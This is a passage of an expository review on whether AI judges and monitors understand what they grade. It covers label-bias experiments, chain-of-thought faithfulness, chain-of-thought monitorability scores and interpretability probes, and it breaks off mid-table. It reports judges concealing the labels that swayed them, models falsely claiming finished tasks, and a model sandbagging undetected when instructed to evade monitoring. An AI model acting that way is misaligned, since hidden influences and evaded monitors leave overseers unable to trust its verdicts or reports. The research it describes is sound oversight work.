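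A judge that catches some kinds of error and misses others is naturally described as having partial comprehension. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 63 per cent of the scope edits and half of the strength edits. Depending on the job, such a judge might be useful as a second reader or dangerous to rely on alone.

A judge may also notice a change but give the same grade because the scale is too coarse. Some of the seven judges used so few of the available grades that small differences could be lost. GLM-4.7-Flash's grades, for example, allowed only two usable cut-offs. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each had nine, and their sensitivities were 0.561 and 0.245, so coarseness can't explain most of the difference between them. Chen and colleagues planned a test with a finer scale but haven't run it. More grades wouldn't necessarily help, because a judge can use them inconsistently.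 Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven, gave the same sentence the same grade only 41 per cent of the time.

Or the judge may have noticed the change and reasonably decided it was too small to matter. If a study says a drug "may reduce" pain and a newspaper summary says it "reduces" pain, many editors would accept the summary. The three annotators established that the edited sentences claimed more than the evidence allowed, but they didn't say how much more or whether the difference deserved a lower grade. They also compared sentences in pairs, whereas the judges graded each sentence separately. People who graded the sentences separately might miss many of the edits too, and the experiment has no human sensitivity score to compare with the judges'.

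Some evidence on side-by-side comparison comes from the model that checked the edits, which saw both sentences and noticed only 24 per cent of the scope edits and 9 per cent of the strength edits. In an earlier version of the study, it rejected all 12 strength edits, each time writing that there was a change but that it did not matter. This looks like tolerance, although the notes may not reflect what produced the answers, a problem that experiments on rationales address. The model was also asked whether the new sentence was broader or narrower in scope. A careful reader could answer "the same" when "may" is deleted, because the sentence still covers the same situations.

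Tolerance for small changes can't excuse a judge that misses a plus sign changed to a minus. For other edits, tolerance should have a limit, which a tester can find, for example, by making the edit larger in stages, from "may help some patients" to "helps most patients" to "cures everyone". The stage at which the judge objects shows how much exaggeration it accepts. If it never objects, tolerance for small changes can't explain its verdicts. If it objects only when the word "everyone" appears, the tester can try "no patient failed to recover", which makes a similarly strong claim without that word. A judge that understands the difference but uses too coarse a scale to show it should do better when asked directly which of two sentences makes the stronger claim. Measurements of activations may also show whether a model registers a change that its verdict doesn't reflect.

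The answer affects what the user should do next. A finer scale or a direct comparison can help an overseer that detects small changes but has no way to report them, and clearer instructions can make a lenient one stricter. None of these will help much if the overseer can't distinguish the two claims.

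## Experiments on the reasons an overseer gives

An overseer that marks down a physics answer might explain that the answer's second paragraph confuses speed with acceleration. This explanation seems to show that the overseer understood the answer.

A reader can at least check whether the answer contains the mistake that the explanation names. If it does, the overseer's computation must have registered something about the physics, because a guess would rarely name the right mistake in the right place. An explanation such as "clear and well organised" gives a reader little to check, because it would fit almost any decent answer.

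But the overseer might have marked the answer down for being short and found the mistake only when it had to give a reason. People misreport their reasons too. Shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right didn't give position as a reason. Similarly, a model can describe one method of adding while using another. Reading the rationale more closely won't show what led to the verdict, so researchers change something that should be irrelevant and see what happens to the verdict and the rationale.

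### Labels that should make no difference

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of texts with an invented label on each text. One hundred pairs came from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' plain-language answers to questions, and one hundred were short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each label was a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (expert, human, language model or unknown). The models chose the better text and then gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, kept the texts in the same order, and asked again.

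Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when that text has label *a* and the other has label *b*. The shift is

$$V=s(a,b)-s(b,a)$$

and a judge that ignores the labels has *V* = 0. GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72 per cent of the time when it had the 2025 label and its rival the 1950 label, but only 42 per cent of the time when the labels were the other way round, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For the stories, the two shifts were 16 and 4. Gemini also favoured stories with a "human" label over those with a "language model" label by 22 points.

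Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales. Both wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72 times when that answer was labelled 2025. In at least 30 of those cases, it would have chosen the other answer if the labels had been swapped. A fully candid judge would have mentioned the date in at least those 30 rationales.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but *V* is a net figure. If swapping the labels moved 20 verdicts out of 100 in one direction and 5 in the other, *V* would be 15 points even though 25 verdicts had changed. The share of verdicts that flipped may therefore be higher than *V*. But a shift of 3 or 4 points on 100 pairs may be due to chance.

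*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. For some of the short-story results, the table shows the shift, in percentage points, and the share of rationales that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950: shift | Mentioned | Human over language model: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
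|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku very strongly preferred stories with the 2025 label, but its rationales never mentioned the date. Gender labels made almost no difference to any judge, with shifts between −6 and +4 points, and no rationale mentioned them.

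Mentions were more common for the factual answers, but the labels still had an effect. On ELI5, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its rationales and had a shift of 37 points, while Qwen3 235B mentioned it in 57 per cent and had a shift of 32 points. A mention also doesn't show that a label mattered. Qwen3 235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46 per cent of its ELI5 rationales, but the net shift was only 3 points. If it was giving ethnicity as a reason for those verdicts, most of those rationales probably overstated the label's influence.

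It might be reasonable for a judge to use some of these labels, because an explanation from 1950 could be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right about points that the judge can't check. These reasons apply more to factual answers than to stories. They also don't justify leaving the labels out of the rationales, because a reader would conclude that the labels had played no part.

The experiments have some limits. The judges gave their verdicts before their reasons, so the reasons could only justify choices already made. For ELI5, the instructions asked about correctness and clarity, which may have encouraged the judges to write only about those. The two studies also share a lead researcher, a design and datasets, and their date results for GPT-4o are identical, so the later study extends the earlier one rather than independently replicating it. All six models in the later study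 are now old.

### When the verdict stays and the reasons move

A label can also change an overseer's reasons without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for both effects by having five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, compare pairs of summaries under five conditions.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | Two summaries without labels |
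| Truth | Labels that attribute one summary to a language model and the other to older software that copies out key sentences |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that says nothing about quality |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels, followed by a correction |

Let *X* be the texts, *C* the labels, *r* the verdict and *e* the rationale. A judge passes the test if changing *C* while *X* stays fixed affects neither the verdicts nor any measurable property *φ* of the rationales:

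$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

Tapwal and colleagues call a change in the verdicts outcome anchoring and a change in the rationales rationale anchoring.

Most of the tests used two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither summary was really better. Two people checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties. Using such paraphrases is a good way to isolate the effect of labels, although it means that even one of the "Truth" labels was false.

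Gemma 2 9B preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs with a plain prompt and no labels, and in all 1,000 with the "Truth" labels. If it was following the labels, swapping them should have made it prefer summary 2, but it still preferred summary 1 in 800 pairs. Mistral 7B preferred summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both conditions.

The paper's main text reports almost no movement towards the misleading labels, but its appendix describes the same results as strong anchoring. The counts show that the judges reacted to the presence of labels, but not that the judges followed them.

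The Reveal-After condition has a similar problem. Mistral 7B changed 76 per cent of its verdicts after being told that the labels had been swapped, even though it gave the same verdict for every pair in the separate Truth and Flip tests. It may have been reacting to the correction itself rather than to the corrected labels.

To measure changes in the rationales alone, the researchers took the pairs on which the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated the distance

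$$\delta=\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}$$

where *θ* is the angle between the two embeddings. They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. These figures are hard to believe as average distances. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, which would mean that two comments on the same pair of summaries pointed in largely opposite directions. The numbers may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. Even then, a judge can reword a reason without changing it.

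A more useful measure is how often the rationale leaned towards the label's description when the verdict hadn't changed. This happened in about 43 per cent of cases for Mistral 7B and 25 to 35 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but in no more than about 10 per cent for the other three models. Placebo badges had about the same effect as source labels on the two susceptible models. An audit of verdicts alone would miss this leaning. Repeating the measurement on rationales written without labels would show how much of it was due to the labels.

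### Writing down the evidence first

If an overseer can invent reasons for a verdict it has already given, an obvious remedy is to ask for the evidence first. Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts for judging summaries. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In their own method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge works in separate stages. It first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes, and the total scores decide the verdict.

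| Prompt | Ties per 1,000 pairs, no labels | Ties per 1,000 pairs, "Truth" labels | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 76–85% |
| Structured | 710–840 | 76–215 | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 824–937 | 825–925 | 5–22% |

Labels hardly affected the judges that wrote down their evidence first. With the "Truth" labels, for example, Gemma 2 9B rated 925 pairs as ties and split the others 39 to 36.

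This apparent success doesn't show that Proof-Before-Preference improves judgement, because a tie was nearly always the right answer, and a judge that called everything a tie would resist the labels even better. Researchers also need to test its sensitivity, using pairs in which one summary is slightly but definitely better. Tapwal and colleagues do report that judges nearly always preferred a language model's summary to one by the older software. But that difference in quality is too large to reveal much about finer judgements, and they don't give separate results for the three prompts.

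The claim that the structured prompt made judges more susceptible than the plain one also needs qualification. Gemma 2 9B already preferred summary 1 in 540 pairs with the plain prompt, so labels could add at most 460. With the structured prompt, it started at 97 and rose to 680, which was a larger rise but a weaker final preference than with the plain prompt. The table does show that naming the criteria wasn't enough to keep the judges at a tie once labels appeared.

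Writing the evidence first is useful regardless of these results, because a person can look up the quotations. But a judge that already favours one summary could collect only evidence supporting it. A tester could check whether the score depends on the notes by changing one, for instance by replacing a correct observation with a false one.

### Hints in exam questions, and questions without hints

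The label experiments resemble earlier work on chains of thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a cue that favoured one answer. According to the summary in *The Silent Judge*, the models' chains of thought supported that answer without mentioning the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The models often followed a hint but rarely mentioned it.

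*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) avoids planted hints, which a critic could call unnatural, by using ordinary questions in opposite pairs. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but no consistent standard supports both answers.

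The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs. They called a pair unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors went in the same direction. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with DeepSeek R1 at 0.37 per cent. These rates are much lower than the failure rates in hint experiments, partly because nobody had planted anything to mislead the models.

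The inconsistent answers may have come from differences in recall, rather than from models settling on an answer and then looking for reasons. A change in wording might have led a model to recall different facts, such as two different release dates for the same film, and honest reasoning from those facts would then give inconsistent answers. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. But in the typical model with enough cases to analyse, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs, which differences in recall can't explain.

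Testers can easily adapt this method to overseers because it needs no labels or hints. They can ask whether answer A is better than answer B, then whether B is better than A, and compare the overseer's reasons when it says yes to both. If it praises A for being brief and then praises B for being thorough, at least one of those reasons is suspect.

The same researchers found a different fault in solutions to hard mathematics problems. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

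$$2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have found, after "careful examination of the constraints", that there was no solution for any *n* of 2 or more. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but no such examination appears in its working. In a separate conversation, the same model called the step invalid. An overseer's statement that it has checked every line of a proof could be just as empty, even when its verdict is right.

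Models that reasoned at length had fewer of these faults than ordinary models from the same developers. Arcuschin and colleagues also stress that their tests detected no unfaithfulness in most of the chains of thought. They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming that an answer is good.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. Too many things influence a model's calculation for any readable text to list them all. Someone who says she took the train because it was cheaper hasn't lied by leaving out that she also dislikes driving.

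They first replicated the usual result with three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or marked it with black squares. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases.

They then tested whether those silent chains of thought had still helped to produce the answer. In one test, they replaced the entire chain with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model and hint, so some of the chains had helped to produce the answer.

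Another test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and chain of thought *c*, and let *x<sub>h</sub>* and *c<sub>h</sub>* be the question with the hint and the chain written in response to it. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)]$$

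To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint but keep the chain of thought the model wrote with the hint present. If the hinted answer is still more likely than it was before the hint was added, the chain must carry some of the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, this happened for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor.

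These results are good evidence against the view that a silent chain of thought has no effect on the model's answer. They are less reassuring to someone relying on an overseer. Suppose an overseer sees a label saying that an expert wrote an answer, builds a one-sided case for the answer because of that label, and bases its verdict on that case. The argument did produce the verdict, but the reader still doesn't know that the overseer argued that way because of the label.

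Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention it. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of those mentioned it, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This came close to 90 per cent with 16 responses for Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, but stayed nearly flat for the other kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single chains are often incomplete, and argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint.

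Random mentions can produce both patterns. A model that mentions a hint at random in 13 per cent of its responses has an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. For a hint it mentions in only 0.5 per cent of responses, the chance is 8 per cent. In any case, the user of an overseer normally gets one rationale rather than sixteen, and needs to know what it leaves out.

The researchers' method of detecting mentions was also unreliable. They used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time but found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava disclose this, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

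A rationale can reasonably omit a minor influence, but incompleteness is a weak defence of the rationales Claude 3 Haiku gave for its story verdicts. The date label alone was enough to reverse at least 71 in 100 of those verdicts, and two sentences are enough to mention a factor that important. To test whether the rationales were merely incomplete, a researcher could ask for longer ones, or ask the judge directly whether the date had affected its choice.

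### Reasoning that a model needs

A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model couldn't have reached it without one. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, so their written working is usually a record of how they got the answer. But people can say which of two songs they prefer without writing anything down, so an explanation they write later may have little to do with how they chose.

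To check a long calculation, an overseer may have to write out intermediate results, which a reader can follow, but it can probably judge the tone of a letter without writing any reasoning. A tester can compare the overseer's accuracy with and without written reasoning. A large drop without it suggests that the overseer partly relied on what it wrote. When Bavaresco and colleagues had models reason step by step before judging the items in JUDGE-BENCH, the models' agreement with people didn't reliably improve, so they may not have needed the reasoning they wrote.

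Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI met the same issue in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one set of tasks, the tools fail or essential information is missing, and some models claim to have finished anyway. Their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, missed more cases here than in their other tests of misconduct. The researchers suggest this is because the model only has to lie about having done the task, which takes no planning and so need not appear in its chain of thought.

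### Watching a worker and vouching for an overseer

Guan and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful to be useful for monitoring. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is doing harm, from whatever the monitor can see. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the monitor. For example, a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French doesn't help a monitor that can't read French.

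Their score is the product of two rates:

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real misconduct cases the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike raw agreement, the score doesn't rise just because misconduct is rare.

To get correct labels, they designed situations in which a model's behaviour reveals something about the process behind it. In one, a model can pass the tests for a coding task only by cheating, so a pass shows that it cheated. In another, any correct solution to a mathematics or physics problem must use one of a few known methods, so the monitor can look for signs of one of them. They also added hints or made other changes to the input, and estimated the smallest share of answers that the change must have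 caused, much as the 30 verdicts give a lower bound on GPT-4o's use of the date.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. The models in the study, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, were mostly "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Further reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, didn't materially reduce how monitorable they were.

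In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. Sify reports that OpenAI attributes the decrease to Astra's better control of its own chain of thought, and that in some tests Astra deliberately underperformed without being detected. Researchers had told it to evade monitoring in those tests, so they measure its ability under instruction rather than its usual behaviour. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Gizmodo notes that the company still planned to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

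These results concern chains of thought that people use to monitor a worker. If a coding agent writes that it will fake the test results, its monitor can raise an alarm, and people can investigate without a complete account of the agent's reasoning. Vouching for an overseer is harder, because its user wants to infer that nothing improper affected the verdict from a rationale that mentions nothing improper. The strength of that inference depends on how often an improper influence would have appeared in the rationale.

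Suppose there is a probability *π* that a label swayed the verdict, and that an overseer swayed in this way mentions the label with probability *m*. Suppose also that it never mentions a label that had no effect. If the rationale doesn't mention the label, the probability that the label swayed the verdict is

$$P=\frac{\pi(1-m)}{1-\pi m}$$

If *π* is 30 per cent and *m* is 5 per cent, *P* is 29 per cent, so the user learns almost nothing from reading the rationale. If *m* is 90 per cent, *P* falls to 4 per cent, and a clean rationale is useful evidence. When *m* is zero, as it was for GPT-4o's date labels, no number of clean rationales changes the probability.

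Anyone who wants to vouch for an overseer based on the reasons it gives therefore has to measure *m* for that overseer and that kind of influence, using experiments like those with labels and hints. The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a reason to measure *m* again whenever the model changes.

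## Evidence from inside the model

Anything that influenced an overseer's verdict must have passed through its activations, whether or not it appears in the rationale. Researchers have several ways to interpret these activations.

### Probes, interventions and tracing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an overseer registers errors in proofs. She gives it a thousand proofs, half of them faulty, and records the activations at one layer, or stage, of the calculation. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that sees only those activations, to tell the faulty proofs from the sound ones. A typical probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

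$$p(\text{faulty}\mid \mathbf{h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. If the probe also works on proofs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that separates faulty proofs from sound ones. The overseer may still not use that information when it judges a proof.

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene: they alter the activations in the middle of the calculation and watch the output. In steering, they add a pattern **v**, such as the average difference between the activations for faulty and sound proofs:

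$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Researchers can add a pattern to the overseer's activations or subtract it, with the number *α* setting the strength. If adding the pattern makes the overseer reject sound proofs, and subtracting it makes the overseer approve faulty ones, the pattern can affect the verdict. Almost any large disturbance might change an output, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random pattern of the same size. They can also delete a pattern, or copy activations from one run into another.

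Tracing follows the calculation from the input to the answer. Researchers break the activations into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a number ending in 6. They estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and check the resulting diagram with interventions.

### Having information and using it

Three findings would together be strong evidence of comprehension in the working sense:

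1. The activations represent the judged property itself, and not only surface cues that accompany it.
2. The verdict depends on this representation, so altering the representation changes the verdict in the expected direction.
3. The verdict still depends on it in unfamiliar cases.

A successful probe is evidence about only the first of these, and sometimes not even that. Chen and colleagues found that their seven judges missed most of the edits that strengthened a scientific claim. They argue that models represent how firmly a claim is stated, but that judges fail to use this information. They didn't probe their own judges, so they rely on other researchers' work to show that models represent it. One of the papers they rely on, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), probed 22 open-weight models for the strength of the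 evidence behind medical claims, graded as high, moderate, low or very low.

The probe results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from a category above a random example from outside it. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, typical model | 71.8 |
| Classifier that uses only the words and letter sequences in the claim | 78.9 |
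| Probe tested on a grading system it wasn't trained on | 52.0 |

The probe detected a signal in every model, but a classifier that used no language model did better, and the probe was nearly useless on a new grading system. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the signal largely reflects vocabulary. Steering six of the models along the probe's direction changed their expressed certainty no more than steering them along a random direction did.

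When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, they were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the probe. He takes this to mean that the models carry a signal they don't express. But 48.5 per cent of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been right more often than either. About 96 per cent of the graded claims also came from single trials, and he graded these by how rigorous each trial was compared with the others. The models saw only a statement of the trial's findings, and a doctor couldn't tell from a sentence saying that a drug lowered blood pressure how carefully the trial had been run.

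There is better evidence of models failing to use what they can work out. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, an analyst had studied 2,400 customers and put the share who stayed at 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. With that many customers, the interval should be about

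$$75\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2400}}\approx75\%\pm1.7\text{ points}$$

which is nearly 60 times as wide. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time when it reviewed the claim alone. To see whether flaws of this kind mattered in the thread, Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate *ŷ* moved from the other sources' average *c* towards the analyst's figure *a*:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

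When nobody in the thread agreed with the analyst, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. These averages cover three scenarios, and models partly discounted the impossible figures in the customer scenario. In the marketing scenario, they rarely found the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so they may have been unable to spot it.

Pradhan and Goley also probed two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Probes trained on one scenario and tested on another separated valid from impossible statistics well when the claim appeared alone (0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing), but hardly at all when it appeared in the thread (0.52 and 0.56). These averages score a probe that gets every case backwards as perfect, and probes trained on the public-health scenario always did this when tested on the customer one. The models therefore contained information about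 each particular flaw, but probably no shared signal that the numbers were impossible.

The models did have a shared signal for whether a source described its methods in the style of sound analysis. Probes for this signal worked across scenarios, even in the thread, and interventions showed that the description affected the estimate. The models gave the description nearly the same credit when the numbers beside it were impossible, so it worked as a surface cue here, although it is reasonable to trust a source more for using a good method.

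### Judge models under the probe

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight evaluators. They asked whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information needed for the right one, or has it but doesn't use it. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The table gives the average share of correct choices for 50 judges on LLMBar and JudgeBench.

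| | LLMBar | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 | 0.545 |
| Classifier that uses only length | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the judge's activations | 0.846 | 0.548 |

On LLMBar the judges did worse than chance, while probes on their activations were right 85 per cent of the time. Picking the shorter answer achieves most of that accuracy, because the shorter answer is usually the better one in this set. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore carry some information about quality beyond those nine features.

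The JudgeBench result is less encouraging. The probe did no better than the verdicts, so there was no sign that these judges internally represented which answer was correct. The audit by Norman and colleagues found that many stronger models do much better on JudgeBench, and those models' activations might look quite different.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges. Switching off a few components that carried position bias reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random components. Deleting the pattern for length removed the bias towards long answers, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before. Their agreement should have risen if they had been ready to judge by quality once the length bias was gone. The researchers say they have shown that information about the better answer is present and that some internal components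 influence the verdict, but not that the judge used the information to reach its verdict.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in judges' activations. They gave judges the same answer with and without an irrelevant addition, such as a note that most earlier reviewers disliked it, and recorded how the activations changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, adding this pattern of change to the activations for an unaltered answer shifted the score much as the irrelevant text would have. Subtracting it from the activations for an altered answer restored the original score, while random patterns had about a tenth of the effect. The patterns also helped to predict unfair scores on three held-out benchmarks, with an AUROC of 82, compared with about 63 for a method that used only the text. Xu and colleagues add that even if a pattern can change a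 score, the judge may not normally use that pattern to reach the score.

Researchers have at least some evidence that models represent surface cues, that these representations influence the verdict, and that this persists on new material. They have much less evidence for the properties being judged, partly because cues are easier to study. A researcher can add a note about earlier reviewers to an answer without changing anything else, but it is difficult to change only the answer's quality.

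A probe's results also depend on the labels used to train it. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes on small models to match the evaluations of a powerful proprietary one. Such a probe may produce similar scores with less compute, but it can also reproduce the larger model's mistakes.

A probe may fail in unfamiliar cases even if the model does not. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the scores of probes for the correctness of medical answers fell by 0.064 to 0.126 when the wording moved away from textbook style, and by more when the questions came from a different collection. The models may have represented correctness differently in the new cases, or the probes may have learnt something peculiar to the textbook questions. To test an overseer's comprehension, researchers need to intervene in the new cases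 as well and see whether the verdict changes.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

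The model explained its process incorrectly, but it got the sum right, using a method that depends on both numbers. An overseer could likewise check an answer properly and then misdescribe how it did so.

The last-digit features were also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. In one, the model was predicting the year of an academic journal from its volume number, which requires adding the volume number to a starting year. Part of the model's method for addition thus carried over to an unfamiliar setting, which is the kind of evidence needed to claim comprehension. However, adding two small numbers is much simpler than judging an essay, and the researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

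### Board games and bundles of rules

Some of the strongest evidence that models build usable internal representations comes from the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes on the model's activations could identify whether each square was empty, black or white, with errors on fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes on an untrained network.

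The researchers then altered the activations as though a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. So the model represented the board and used that representation to predict moves, even in positions it could never have met in training. This also weakens the octopus argument, at least for a small closed world, because the model had recovered the state of a board from text that only listed moves.

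A later analysis, from 2024, argued that the model had learnt "a bag of heuristics". Many of its components seemed to apply narrow rules about particular squares, such as which discs to update immediately after a certain move if certain neighbouring squares were occupied. The analysis found many such rules, whereas a programmer would have written one general rule for capturing discs.

Both sides can be right, because the model may really use a board representation that it computes with hundreds of local rules. The important question for an overseer is how well such rules generalise. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) gives an example of rules that generalised poorly. The researchers trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it nearly always gave valid directions. But the street map implied by its directions contained impossible streets,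 and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. An overseer with a similar patchwork of rules about proofs might mark ordinary proofs well but misjudge an unusual argument.

### Competing answers and a global workspace

Othello positions have a definite right answer, but an overseer often has to weigh conflicting information. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one example, they told the model falsely that the artist George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he had worked. The model had already given the correct answer, Paris, without the false statement.

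The researchers took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, for example, they counted the activation as representing Paris. They define a belief as a representation of this kind that guides behaviour, and measure its dominance by how often it appears. The score in the table is the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one.

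| Input | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
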